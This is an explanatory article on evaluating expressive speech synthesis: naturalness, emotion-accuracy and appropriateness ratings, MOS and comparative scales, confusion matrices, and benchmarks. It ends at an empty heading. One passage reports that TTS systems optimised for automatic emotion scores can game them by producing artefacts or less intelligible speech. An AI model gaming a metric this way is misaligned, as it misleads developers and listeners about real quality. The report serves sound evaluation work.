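# Listening tests for expressive speech synthesis: emotion accuracy and situational appropriateness

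## What listeners are asked about expressive synthetic speech

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written words into spoken audio for phone lines, screen readers, audiobooks and voice assistants. Expressive TTS also varies the prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, timing and pausing of speech. Prosody and voice quality (breathy, tense, creaky) together make up the delivery, or how a person or machine says a sentence. Developers mostly judge a delivery by running a listening test, in which they play a short recording to a group of people, called raters, ask each one a question and average the answers.

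Take a caller who tells a voice assistant that a parent has died. The assistant answers "Thank you for telling me" in a bright voice. Nothing is wrong with the words, and a considerate human agent could use the same ones. The fault is all in the delivery. Now suppose the developer gives the recording to three groups of ten raters, with a different question for each group. (The results below are invented, to show how the arithmetic runs.)

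| Construct | What the raters hear | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | The reply alone | How much does this sound like a person speaking? (1 to 5) | Six raters give 5 and four give 4: average 4.6 |
| Emotion accuracy | The reply alone | Which emotion do you hear: happy, sad, angry or neutral? | Nine of ten choose "happy", as the developer intended: 90% |
| Appropriateness | The caller's sentence, then the reply | How well does this way of speaking suit the moment? (1 to 5) | Seven raters give 1, two give 2 and one gives 3: average 1.4 |

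The listeners in this test are right that the voice sounds human and happy, but a happy voice is inappropriate for a person who reported a death a few seconds earlier.

### What each answer can support

Naturalness is how much the speech sounds like a person speaking, and raters usually judge it without any context. A high score supports the claim that the system produces human-sounding audio, but that claim is imprecise. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide for reviewers of speech papers, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) call the concept "underspecified" because impressions of naturalness shift with the context and the rater. They add that authors often report "naturalness" when raters answered a differently worded question.

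Emotion accuracy is how often raters hear the emotion that the developer or an upstream program requested. High accuracy supports the claim that when the system is asked for cheerfulness, people will hear cheerfulness. A company that sells a TTS engine with an emotion setting may not need to show anything more. On that view, the engine succeeded with the bright reply, and whatever component chose "cheerful" made the mistake.

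Appropriateness is how well a delivery suits the conversation and situation. Of the three constructs, only this one is relevant to a claim such as "the assistant responds suitably to distressed callers". Appropriateness ratings cover both the system's choice of tone and how well it produces that tone, but they apply only to situations like those the raters judged, so a good score on bereavement calls is not evidence about billing complaints.

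Cooper and colleagues state the general rule that an evaluation has to address the claim being made. A paper about imitating a particular speaker, for example, should measure similarity to that speaker. By the same rule, a naturalness score of 4.6 doesn't support a developer's claim that an assistant is empathetic. Some recent work does separate these qualities. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) lists emotional appropriateness as one of ten dimensions of speech quality, alongside phonetic accuracy and intonation, and *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* (2026) is entirely about how well speech fits the surrounding narrative.

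### Where the mean opinion score came from

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of ratings on a scale like the ones in the table, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The standard reference for it is Recommendation P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality*, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, approved in 1996. P.800 succeeded an older P.80 and is still in force as part of a series of standards on telephone transmission quality.

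Telephone engineers know what the best possible result is, because a perfect line would deliver the speaker's voice unchanged. TTS developers have no such reference, but Wagner, Beskow and colleagues (2019), in *Speech Synthesis Evaluation*, identify this "undisturbed reference signal" as the assumption that TTS testing inherited. They add that telephone engineers could also disregard the purpose of the call and the listening situation, and treated both as confounds to control.

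This is sensible for a telephone line. If a human agent answers the bereaved caller too brightly, an engineer would still be right to give the line a 5 for carrying the agent's voice without noise. But a TTS system produces the delivery as well as the sound, and the telephone protocol holds delivery constant, so it doesn't test whether the tone suits the caller.

The ITU (1994) designed a separate test for synthetic speech, Recommendation P.85, for services such as directory inquiries, weather forecasts and mail order. Raters answer questions about the content of a message before they rate the voice, so they have to listen for information as a customer would. Sityaev, Knill and Burrows (2006) reported in *Comparison of the ITU-t p.85 standard to other methods* that few people had accepted or used P.85, and that MOS-based tests of naturalness were more common.

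*Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on responsible TTS evaluation, describes how early researchers looked at spectrograms and pitch curves and listened informally. They moved on to structured preference tests between pairs of recordings, and later settled on MOS as the standard measure of naturalness, which remains the dominant protocol. Even within telephony, a MOS value can be ambiguous. The ITU issued a separate document, *Mean Opinion Score (MOS) terminology*, to prevent confusion over whether a value described listening, talking or conversational quality, and whether it came from people or from a model.

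### One sentence, many deliveries

A synthesiser has no equivalent of the undisturbed signal because a written sentence does not determine how it should be spoken. *Is Natural Always Appropriate?* (Woszczyk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls text-to-speech "fundamentally a one-to-many problem" because a speaker can say the same sentence in many ways and still be intelligible.

An assistant might say "Thank you for telling me" after hearing about a death, a gas leak, a new address or a pregnancy. A brisk delivery suits the gas leak, and a very bright one can suit the pregnancy. Several deliveries would suit the death. One agent might speak low and slowly, while another might keep her voice level and pause before going on. A sob would be inappropriate, although a person could produce one. More than one delivery can therefore fit, but far from all do. Which ones fit depends on the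 preceding turn, so they can't be identified from the sentence alone.

Measuring how far synthetic speech departs from one good human recording is unreliable, because a suitable reply with a different melody would score badly. The usual measurement compares pitch curves, so it also ignores rhythm, stress and intensity, as Yang and colleagues point out.

Some deliveries can probably be appropriate without sounding natural, so a test of appropriateness is not simply a stricter test of naturalness. Woszczyk and colleagues had 150 native English speakers rate 30 sentences, each spoken by five TTS systems and in a reference recording. The raters judged how human-like each recording was, and how convincing it was in each of five roles. For an actor, the two ratings tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.47 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). For an animated character, they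 were nearly unrelated, at 0.08. For an AI assistant, the correlation was −0.44, meaning that the more human-like recordings tended to be less convincing in that role.

Much of that negative figure may come from two systems. Kokoro, a small model with very even prosody, did well as an assistant despite low human-likeness, while Kyutai-TTS, which was trained on raw conversation, sounded human but did poorly as an assistant. With only five systems tested, a different five might give a different figure. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another about the synthetic speech. They heard isolated sentences rather than replies to a caller, so they judged whether a voice was convincing as an assistant in general. The study is good evidence that how natural a voice sounds and how well it suits a role can differ, but it didn't test whether speech suits a particular moment.

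### The case for judging speech by its fit

Wagner and colleagues argued for appropriateness in 2019, based on how people talk. Speakers constantly adjust to the social setting (tutoring, chatting, arguing, counselling), to a listener who is distracted or hard of hearing, to how predictable their words are, and to noise in the room. If all human speech is shaped by its setting, then none of it is neutral, and no single style can be the standard for judging other speech.

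Wagner and colleagues imagine a skilled actor reading a poem almost perfectly. Nobody would call the same delivery perfect in a telephone inquiry, although the sound is unchanged. Replacing the read-aloud standard with a conversational one, as some researchers had proposed, doesn't solve the problem, because reading aloud suits a child who wants a story. The remaining option is to ask how well a style fits its use. Wagner and colleagues compare this to an audition, in which a director tries several actors in a series of scenes until one suits the part.

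The evidence that a voice seems good when it matches what people expect was mixed. Some people prefer a robot that sounds like a robot, with the artefacts of old synthesis methods that raters mark down in ordinary listening tests. A study of voices for Pepper, a humanoid robot, in sessions with autistic children gave the idea some support. Another study found that people preferred human voices in more complex tasks, though this may only be because older synthetic speech was tiring to follow.

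The 2019 paper's programme also doesn't cover the bereaved caller. Its table lists what each application needs: a screen reader must be intelligible at high speed, a leisure audiobook slow and expressive, and a virtual assistant "clear, pleasant". The bright "Thank you for telling me" is clear and pleasant, so a test based on that requirement would pass it. The paper presents the table as a first sketch that isn't based on data. Its argument about social settings applies to single turns of a conversation, but the table only covers whole products, so a designer who borrows from the paper should be clear about which of the two she is using.

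*Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (Bailly, André and colleagues, 2025) restated the case after a January 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It has 22 authors, a larger group than the 2019 paper had. Five of them, including all four seminar organisers, also co-wrote the 2019 paper, so the new paper shows wider support for the same programme rather than an independent discovery of it.

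Bailly and colleagues also object to using recordings as the benchmark. Claims that TTS has reached human level rest on comparisons with recorded human speech, which they call a "category error". The tester substitutes a recording for human speech and then forgets the substitution. They argue that playing back a recording is already a kind of speech synthesis, because a machine emits fixed sound regardless of who is listening. A person talking to someone adjusts her speech as she goes, depending on what she means to do and how the other person reacts.

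In the example, a developer could hire an actor, have her read "Thank you for telling me" from a list in a cheerful studio voice, and use the recording as the human reference. If the synthetic version is indistinguishable from it, the developer can truthfully report parity with human speech, even though both recordings would be badly unsuited to the call.

The objection seems right against the recording as a universal standard, but it has less force against a recording made for the situation under test. If the actor had first heard the caller's sentence and answered it, her reply would still be fixed, but it would be a fair example of how a person might handle that moment, and a useful comparison for the synthetic one. One-to-many still applies, so it would be one good answer among several. Without a fixed reference, however, a "5" no longer has an agreed meaning beyond each rater's own judgment,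 and raters can disagree about what suits a situation in ways they seldom do about a crackling line.

### What the older tests are good for

The critics leave some room for ratings of isolated sentences. Wagner and colleagues offer other methods as "alternatives, or at least supplements" to the traditional ones, and Cooper and colleagues accept that papers built on a basic MOS test still interest researchers, provided that the test can distinguish between the systems. Yang and colleagues complain that any careful listening test is expensive to recruit for and takes a lot of time. Tests of isolated sentences are still cheaper and quicker than tests with context, which require somebody to write or find conversations and every rater to go through them.

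They are also familiar to reviewers, so authors can cite the protocol instead of defending it. Bailly and colleagues credit the Blizzard Challenge, a shared evaluation of TTS systems that began in 2005, with making comparison across the years possible by keeping its methods steady, but they also blame it for entrenching the field's habits. However, Cooper and colleagues warn that MOS values from different listening tests can't be compared, so a developer who wants a comparison has to put the rival system into the same test.

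Ratings of isolated sentences mainly catch gross faults, such as a buzzing voice, a swallowed syllable or stress on the wrong word, which listeners can hear without any context. Bailly and colleagues concede that a single scale may have been enough when such faults separated one system from the next. It separates the best systems much less well now. In the recent Blizzard results they cite, raters who scored isolated sentences could not tell current TTS from human recordings, but closer comparisons of the same sentences still revealed weaknesses.

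Ratings of naturalness and emotion also help explain a low score for appropriateness. If the bright reply had scored 1.4 for appropriateness and 2.0 for naturalness, the developer would first suspect the audio. If naturalness had been high but only two in ten raters had heard the intended emotion, she would look at how the system renders emotions. Since the reply scored 4.6 for naturalness and 90% of raters heard the intended emotion, the problem is most likely the decision to sound cheerful. A better synthesiser would make the reply more convincingly cheerful but no more appropriate.

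## Testing whether listeners recognise the intended emotion

The 90% score for the bright "Thank you for telling me" came from a forced-choice test, the most direct way to measure emotion accuracy. The tester chooses the emotions the system should be able to express and writes sentences whose words suit any of them. The system speaks every sentence in every emotion. Raters hear the recordings in shuffled order and pick one label for each from a fixed list.

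*Toward Natural Emotional Text-To-Speech System with Fine-Grained Non-Verbal Expression Control* (Zhou, Atmaja and Sakti, 2026) used this design to test whether cries, laughs and screams make emotion in synthetic speech easier to recognise. Fifteen listeners labelled recordings of 20 ambiguous sentences, such as "what did you do", as happy, sad, fearful or angry. With the added sounds, they picked the intended emotion 78.8% of the time, which the paper describes as a 13.3% improvement on speech alone. Its conclusion gives 82.0% instead, which is the plain average of the scores for the four emotions. Small panels like this are common. *EME-TTS* (2025), a paper on emotion and word emphasis, used 11 listeners.

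### Reading a confusion matrix

An overall percentage doesn't show which emotions the raters mixed up, so testers put the answers in a confusion matrix, like the one below. Its numbers are invented and assume six emotions, 25 recordings of each, and one answer per recording.

| Intended emotion | Chose "happy" | Chose "sad" | Chose "angry" | Chose "fearful" | Chose "surprised" | Chose "neutral" | Recordings |
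|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | **23** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| Sad | 0 | **20** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Angry | 0 | 1 | **22** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Fearful | 0 | 8 | 0 | **15** | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| Surprised | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **23** | 0 | 25 |
| Neutral | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **14** | 25 |
| Times chosen | 25 | 40 | 22 | 18 | 27 | 18 | 150 |

Each row shows what raters called the recordings of one intended emotion. The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 117 of 150, or 78%. The errors are concentrated in the "sad" column, which includes 8 fearful recordings and 11 neutral ones. The system's neutral voice may be too low and slow, or these raters may choose "sad" whenever they are unsure. The developer can't determine which from the matrix, but can use it to decide which recordings to listen to.

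Listeners confuse some emotions even in human speech. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) lists joy and surprise, fear and sadness, and disgust and sadness as the pairs that listeners most often mix up. If the same raters also label human recordings of the same sentences, the tester can see how much of the confusion comes from the synthesiser.

Readers of someone else's confusion matrix also need to know which recordings it includes. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), the majority label matched the emotion assigned to the actor for 78% of neutral recordings and about 61% of happy ones. Keeping only recordings with high agreement among annotators, about half of the 27,854, raised neutral to 93% and improved happy by about 18%. A developer who drops the clips that raters disagreed about will get a similar increase without changing the system.

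### Correcting for guesses and favourite labels

A rater who guesses among six labels will be right one time in six, or 16.7%. To correct for this, the tester subtracts the chance rate from the observed rate and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

(0.78 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.74

A score of 0 means raters did no better than guessing, and 1 means they made no mistakes. The correction matters when comparing tests that offer different numbers of labels. Zhou and colleagues' 78.8% is slightly higher than the invented 78%, but their test offered only four labels, so chance was 25% and the corrected score is 0.72.

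This formula assumes that people guess evenly, and the invented raters clearly didn't, since they chose "sad" 40 times and "angry" 22 times. Someone who answered "sad" to every recording would identify all the sad ones. H. L. Wagner (1993), in *On measuring performance in category judgment studies of nonverbal behavior*, proposed the unbiased hit rate to deal with this. It multiplies the share of sad recordings that raters called "sad" by the share of "sad" answers that were right:

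(20/25) × (20/40) = 0.40

Anger scores (22/25) × (22/22) = 0.88. Sadness scores 0.40, below neutral at 0.44, even though raters recognised 80% of the sad recordings and only 56% of the neutral ones. With six equally common emotions, guessing would score 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.03, so that is the baseline for the 0.40, not 16.7%.

Wagner reviewed papers published between 1979 and 1991 that reported accuracy separately for each category. Almost all contained at least one of three errors, in the accuracy measure, the chance level or the statistical test.

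In *Introducing the Geneva Multimodal Expression Corpus for experimental research on emotion perception*, Bänziger, Mortillaro and Scherer (2011) calculated his unbiased hit rate for their recordings of acted emotions, but they thought that it generally hides where a bias comes from. A score of 0.40 for sadness can mean that raters recognised most of the sad recordings but also labelled many others as sad, or that they missed half of the sad recordings but rarely mislabelled others as sad. A developer would need to fix different things in each case. Bänziger and colleagues therefore published the full confusion matrices, which seems right for speech synthesis too, with the unbiased hit rate added for convenience.

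### Rating strength or similarity

A tester can also name the target emotion and ask how well the recording conveys it. For *AffectSpeech* (2026), 16 listeners rated "emotion accuracy" on a seven-point agreement scale, so the phrase doesn't always refer to a percentage of correct labels. *EmoTra-TTS* (2026) is about speech that changes emotion within an utterance. Ten evaluators judged whether the first and last emotions were both correct, giving about 250 ratings per system. A list of labels would be awkward for that task. The drawback of naming the target is that raters may then hear it more readily than a caller would.

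Intensity ratings can reveal differences that are too slight for listeners to label confidently. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), ten raters sorted excerpts into frustrated and neutral. They recognised 55.8% of the frustrated excerpts and wrongly called 25.2% of the neutral ones frustrated, for an overall accuracy of 65.3%. But in 88% of pairs, the frustrated excerpt had a higher average intensity rating than the neutral one. Averaging and pairing make that test easier, so the 88% isn't directly comparable with the 65.3%, but the raters still heard something in many voices that they hesitated to call frustration.

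When a system copies its emotion from a sample recording, the tester can ask listeners to judge similarity instead of naming the emotion. In *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) played a reference and two synthetic candidates to five annotators, who said which candidate was closer in emotion. They chose from seven answers, ranging from "clearly closer" for one candidate, through "same", to "clearly closer" for the other. This method suits tones that have no agreed name. The judgment is still hard, since in 176 of the 848 test comparisons (about one in five) there was no majority for the first candidate, the second or "same". Annotators could also choose "same" when neither candidate resembled the reference.

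Many developers replace these listeners with a calculation. A model such as emotion2vec turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the developer measures the cosine similarity between two lists. *CoCoEmo* (2026) includes this measure alongside the probability that the emotion2vec classifier assigns to the target emotion. On the 635 comparisons with a clear human preference, the emotion2vec calculation agreed with the annotators 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

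An earlier paper, *The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), showed one reason for this. The researchers gave the measure a reference clip and two other clips by the same speaker. One had the same emotion as the reference but different words, and the other had the same words but a different emotion. Emotion2vec picked the clip with the matching emotion only 3.4% of the time in one collection of acted speech and 20.1% in another, because it was mostly matching the words.

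### How strong are the objections?

A high score shows that a developer can make the system express the emotion she requests, but not that she requested the right one. This limits what can be concluded from the score, but it isn't a fault in the test. There are other objections, some better supported than others.

**Exaggeration.** Raters will probably recognise an emotion more often in an overacted voice than in a restrained one, because they hear more cues. When Bänziger and colleagues played only the sound of their recordings and offered 18 labels, raters recognised hot anger and panic fear 59% of the time each, but tenderness only 23% and sadness 18%. Anger and fear had also received much higher intensity ratings than tenderness and sadness. Intensity can't fully explain the difference, though, because elated joy was nearly as intense as panic fear and raters recognised it only 28% of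 the time.

A cleaner comparison keeps the emotion the same and changes its intensity. *Sex differences in facial emotion recognition across varying expression intensity levels* did this with videos of faces, and the unbiased hit rate rose from 39.6% at low intensity to 51.5% and then 61.1% as intensity increased. Voices may behave differently, but Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect when they added screams to fearful speech. Accuracy for fear reached 82.7%, which they report as an improvement of about 36%. With crying added, listeners recognised 98.3% of the sad recordings, although they had already done well with speech alone. When participants ranked four ways of adding crying, 56% put a long wail followed by a sob first. An assistant that wailed at the bereaved caller would therefore score almost perfectly for sadness, even though its response would be inappropriate.

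This problem is more extreme when developers train a system to raise an automatic emotion score. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, report that a system can get a high score by producing acoustic artefacts that make the speech sound worse. *HPRO* (2026) describes systems whose emotion scores rise while their speech becomes less intelligible. Human listeners would notice both faults. But a team that keeps choosing whichever version wins its forced-choice test probably runs a milder risk of the same kind, so it should also collect naturalness ratings on the same recordings.

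If the sentence is "I'm so sorry for your loss", raters can answer "sad" from the words alone. Ambiguous sentences mostly remove this clue, and a tester can check by giving a second group only the text and measuring how often they guess the intended emotion. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) applies the same idea to audio models. It compares text, audio and both together, using sentences whose words are neutral, match the voice or conflict with it. The problem is therefore easy to control for, but results from neutral sentences may not apply to real assistants, which seldom use them. A voice that sounds sad on "what did you do" might sound theatrical on an actual condolence.

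Emotion tests usually offer labels such as happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised, disgusted and neutral. A considerate agent speaking to the bereaved caller would probably sound gentle or grave, and neither is on the list. Raters would have to choose "sad" or "neutral", and the tester would mark one of those answers wrong.

Adding labels helps only to a limited extent. Bänziger and colleagues offered "tenderness", but raters spread their answers for the tender recordings across neutral, interest, relief, admiration and several other labels. They called the sad recordings "despair" almost exactly as often as "sadness", so merging those two labels would have roughly doubled the score for those recordings. The difficulty arises partly because quiet emotions sound alike and partly because of how the list divides them. For a support line, testing whether raters can tell gentle speech from cheerful,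 brisk and flat speech would make more sense than testing disgust.

There is less evidence on how culture affects recognition. In *What is the Melody of That Voice?*, 156 Portuguese speakers labelled the Montreal Affective Voices, a set of emotional vocal sounds. They recognised happiness best and surprise worst, which contradicted earlier studies. The difference could come from culture or from some other change between experiments. In a study of faces, *An investigation of the effect of race-based social categorization*, White participants were somewhat more accurate overall than South Asian participants. Zhou and colleagues found a clearer example of cultural difference while looking for training data. A Japanese collection of emotional sounds includes the angry exclamation "onore", which they considered too culturally specific for English. Developers can't use these findings to predict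 how much a score will drop in another country, but the findings are reason enough not to assume that it will carry over.

### WavBench and the borrowed label

Benchmarks for spoken dialogue models, which take in speech and answer in speech, contain far more recordings than a small panel can label. *WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the judge. In one part, the user explicitly asks for a tone, such as "Please respond in a cheerful tone". Gemini labels the reply with one of seven emotions, and the reply counts as correct if the label matches the request. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio scored 95.5%, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni 90.0% and Moonshot's Kimi-Audio 50.3%. How far such judges can be trusted is a separate question, but this is a forced-choice test with a model in place of human raters, and it supports the same claim about steering.

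In another part, the user doesn't ask for any tone, and the model has to infer a suitable one from the conversation. Gemini scores the reply from 1 to 10 for how close its emotion is to a given label, so whether the score measures appropriateness depends on who chose the label and how.

Li and colleagues had a language model write the dialogues from a template. The template's single emotion slot sets both the emotion that the user's words imply and the "appropriate label" for the exchange. If the judge then receives that label, as the templates suggest, a reply to a sad caller scores 10 for sounding exactly sad, and a warm, steady voice would lose points. With an angry caller the result is worse, because the highest-scoring reply would be an angry one. Li and colleagues clearly don't want this, since their own example of a good answer to someone who says "My life is a mess" in an exhausted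 tone is a gentle or empathetic one.

The scores in this part were low. GPT-4o Audio averaged 2.96 for single exchanges and 1.23 for longer conversations, where all five systems averaged between 1.04 and 1.25. Li and colleagues conclude that the models can't maintain a suitable style over several turns. That may be true, but some replies could have received low marks because they comforted the user instead of copying her. We can't tell how many from the averages, which also cover attributes such as age and accent.

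*HumDial-EIBench* (2026) rates how well the voice's tone and warmth match the emotional context on a scale from 1 to 5, instead of using the borrowed label.

### Is steering a precondition?

A developer might accept all of this and still put emotion accuracy first, arguing that if the system can't produce a gentle voice on request, it can't produce one for the bereaved caller either, however well it interprets the call.

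This is right for a TTS engine that takes instructions from another program. The other program might correctly request "gentle", but the caller will hear only what the engine produces. A low score for gentleness would be enough to reject the engine for a bereavement line. It shouldn't be accepted on the strength of a high score for some other emotion, since an engine can wail convincingly and still be unable to sound gentle.

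The argument is weaker for a dialogue model that produces its own speech. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests control on request separately from adaptation to a situation. In the control test, models read out a sentence with specified features, which include "sincere", "perfunctory" and "soothing" as well as the usual emotions. In the adaptation test, they answer a user whose tone of voice matters. Gemini 3 Pro compares each reply with one from a fixed baseline system, and a model's score reflects how often it wins or ties.

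On the Chinese items, Qwen3-Omni-Realtime scored 4.7 out of 100 for control, the lowest of the five models, and 49.3 for adaptation, the second highest. On the English items, Gemini Audio had the highest control score, 66.5, but scored lower than GPT Audio for adaptation, 52.4 to 57.7.

A model that largely fails to follow instructions about its voice can still give replies that compare well in a situation. That doesn't prove that its delivery was suitable, because the scores are relative to a baseline and the adaptation score also counts fluency and relevance, so a model could score well because of what it said rather than how it sounded. Another, less surprising explanation is that a pleasant default voice suits many situations without any steering. For example, Woszczyk and colleagues' raters found Kokoro's very even delivery convincing in the role of an assistant. But a default voice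 isn't enough when one call needs a brisk warning and the next needs condolence.

Liu and colleagues also examined the 67 of 190 Chinese adaptation items that Gemini Audio failed. In 43.3% of these, the model had missed something in the user's voice. For example, one user said sarcastically that somebody's work was truly "perfect", and the model replied that it was glad the user thought so. Better control over its own voice would not have corrected this reply, because the model had treated the sarcasm as praise.

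## Choosing the scale and wording the question

Before recruiting raters, a tester has to decide how they will judge the recordings and exactly what to ask them. Raters might score recordings one at a time, choose between two, or place several on the same slider. The table lists the scales that TTS papers use most often. Testers can use most of them to ask about naturalness, emotion or appropriateness, so a reader can't tell from a scale's name what the test measured.

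| Scale | What the rater does | How the tester computes the score | What it detects | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOS | Hears one recording and picks a point from 1 to 5 | Averages the points | Large differences between systems | Scores depend on what else is in the test, and good systems bunch at the top |
| Comparative MOS (CMOS) | Hears two recordings and says how much better one is, usually from −3 to +3 | Averages the points, reversing the sign when the order was swapped | Small differences between two systems | The winner may still be bad |
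| Forced preference | Picks the better of two recordings, with no ties | Takes the share who chose each one | Which of two systems people prefer | A tiny difference can win every vote |
| MUSHRA | Places several versions of a sentence on a scale from 0 to 100, with a human reference hidden among them | Takes the mean or median for each system | Small differences among several systems | Raters may reward resemblance to the reference |
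| MOS-X | Answers 15 questions about a voice | Averages all the answers, and each group of related ones | Which quality of a voice is weak | One serious fault hardly moves the overall average |
| Emotion and dialogue MOS | Rates the emotion of a reply, or the reply within a dialogue, usually from 1 to 5 | Averages the points | Depends on the exact question | Papers use similar abbreviations for different questions |

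### Scoring one recording at a time

MOS seems to behave more like a relative score than an absolute one, although a 4 is supposed to mean "good" whatever else is in the test. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from an Irish research centre, describes four experiments by Le Maguer, King and Harte, who repeated and extended the listening test from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. They found that MOS was sensitive to the presence of better and worse systems.

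Ratings of appropriateness probably shift in the same way. A level, slightly flat "Thank you for telling me" might get a 5 if the other replies in the test contain giggles or sobs, and a 3 if they all come from considerate human agents. A tester who wants to claim that a system suits bereaved callers, and not only that it outperforms other systems, should therefore include a good human reply and a plainly unsuitable one, and publish their scores next to the system's.

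Averaging also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Dall, Yamagishi and King accept this assumption in *Rating Naturalness in Speech Synthesis* (2014) because an earlier Blizzard Challenge found support for it by comparing the five-point scale with an unnumbered slider. Cooper and colleagues instead treat the points as ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3 by an unknown amount, and recommend statistical tests that rely only on order, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test or the Mann-Whitney U test.

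An average appropriateness score can hide occasional serious failures. Suppose one assistant gets a 4 on every call, while another gets a 5 on three calls out of four and a 1 on the fourth. Both average 4.0, but only the consistent one is suitable for a bereavement line. The share of 1s and 2s is easy to report alongside the average and would show the difference.

Small panels make these problems worse. Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015), in *Are we using enough listeners?*, analysed the 2013 Blizzard data and found that a naturalness MOS test reached a stable level of significance only with more than 30 listeners. More than 60% of the papers they counted at Interspeech 2014, a large speech conference, drew conclusions from fewer than 20 listeners. A test of tone may well need more than 30 if raters disagree more about tone than about naturalness.

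### Comparing recordings directly

Suppose the developer makes the bright reply about half as cheerful and wants to know whether this helped. Twenty raters hear the caller, then both versions in random order, and say how much better or worse the new one suits the moment. In this invented example, six say "much better" (+3), eight "better" (+2), three "slightly better" (+1), one "about the same" (0) and two "slightly worse" (−1). The CMOS is:

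(6 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × −1) / 20 = 35 / 20 = +1.75

In a forced-preference test, the same people would choose the new version 17 or 18 times out of 20, depending on how the undecided rater guessed. If nobody had a preference, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would happen only about 4% of the time, so 17 or 18 out of 20 is strong evidence of an improvement.

Winning a direct comparison doesn't show that the new version is good enough. A voice that is half as cheerful may still be far too cheerful for news of a death, and its average on the five-point scale might only have risen from 1.4 to 2.1. Direct comparison is better for choosing between two versions, but someone still has to check whether the winner is fit to use. That remains true when both versions are played after the caller's sentence, though the added context changes what the raters compare. Sesame, a voice technology company,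 ran a CMOS study both with and without the preceding conversation.

CMOS keeps more information than forced preference because it records the size of the difference. If all 20 raters noticed the same slight improvement between two almost identical versions, the forced preference would be 20 out of 20 and the CMOS only +1. The unanimous vote would make the improvement look larger than it is. Forced preference is quicker to explain, and its results are easy to test for significance, so it suits a simple decision about which of two versions to ship.

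The ITU designed MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor") to test audio systems that degrade a known original. Raters hear the labelled original, then a set of unlabelled versions that includes the original again and a deliberately poor copy, called the anchor. A rater who gives the hidden original a low score probably wasn't listening carefully, and the anchor gives all raters the same idea of what "bad" means.

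Most of that structure disappears when testers apply MUSHRA to synthetic speech. Cooper and colleagues point out that TTS has no anchors, so a true MUSHRA test doesn't exist and the scores are as relative as MOS. The study that ADAPT summarises recommends MUSHRA as a more robust alternative for now, which is slightly awkward, especially as Le Maguer worked on both papers. The two positions are compatible if MUSHRA is better because raters hear the versions side by side and notice small differences, rather than because a score of 70 means anything by itself.

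The labelled reference is a more serious problem for appropriateness. If raters know that one agent's low, slow reply is the reference, they may mark down a level, unhurried reply for being different, even though it would suit the caller just as well. The tester can avoid this by including the human reply among the others without a label. An anchor may be easier to make for appropriateness than for naturalness, because an actor can deliver the reply in a way that almost everyone would find wrong.

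### What the 2023 Blizzard Challenge found

The 2023 Blizzard Challenge shows how much the choice of scale can affect a conclusion. For the main task, teams built a French voice from 51 hours of recordings by one audiobook reader. *Le Challenge Blizzard 2023* (Perrotin, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) lists 18 teams and two benchmark systems.

Isolated ratings did not separate the best systems from the human reader, but direct comparisons still found weaknesses. Cooper and colleagues cite the organisers' analysis among the evidence that MOS tests of naturalness have become saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between good systems. They also warn reviewers to be cautious when a paper describes two systems as equivalent because a test found no significant difference, since the test may have been too insensitive to detect one.

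Direct comparison can still leave systems tied, and a system's score is hard to interpret without the scores of the other entries. According to *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023), DeepZen's entry came joint second in the MUSHRA tests for both of the year's tasks, although its median was 0.75 in the main task and 0.68 in the other, which involved copying a different speaker from about two hours of recordings.

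A tester who switches from MOS to the more sensitive MUSHRA but still asks about quality will only measure quality more precisely. *The Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023) lists speech quality, speaker similarity and intelligibility as the qualities under test, none of which covers whether a delivery suits its passage. Blizzard organisers had asked about "appropriateness" in 2009, but only for one task built around a specific application.

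### Asking several questions at once

MOS-X extends MOS to 15 questions covering intelligibility, naturalness, prosody and the social impression a voice makes. Ferris (2016), in *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis*, used it to compare voices he had built by joining short pieces of recorded speech. Separate scores are useful for systems like his because a voice can be easy to understand but have an odd rhythm, which a single score would hide.

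The bright reply would score well on almost all of MOS-X. It sounds clear and human, with smooth intonation, and it would gain points on the social impression question about whether the voice sounds enthusiastic, even though enthusiasm is inappropriate here. Adding a sixteenth question, about appropriateness, would help only if the tester reports its score separately. On MOS-X's seven-point scale, fifteen answers of 6 and one of 1 average 5.7, which is still a good score.

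Papers on conversational TTS often use a smaller set of questions with their own abbreviations. SMOS is usually a rating of similarity to a particular speaker, and EMOS is usually a rating of some aspect of emotion. N-DMOS and E-DMOS are dialogue-level ratings of naturalness and emotion, so raters hear the reply as part of a conversation. But in telephony, DMOS has long meant "degradation MOS", a rating of how much worse a recording sounds than the original.

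Emotion scores need the most care because authors may use EMOS or E-DMOS for a question about either emotion accuracy or appropriateness. Readers have to find the question's exact wording before using the score.

### How a few words change the ratings

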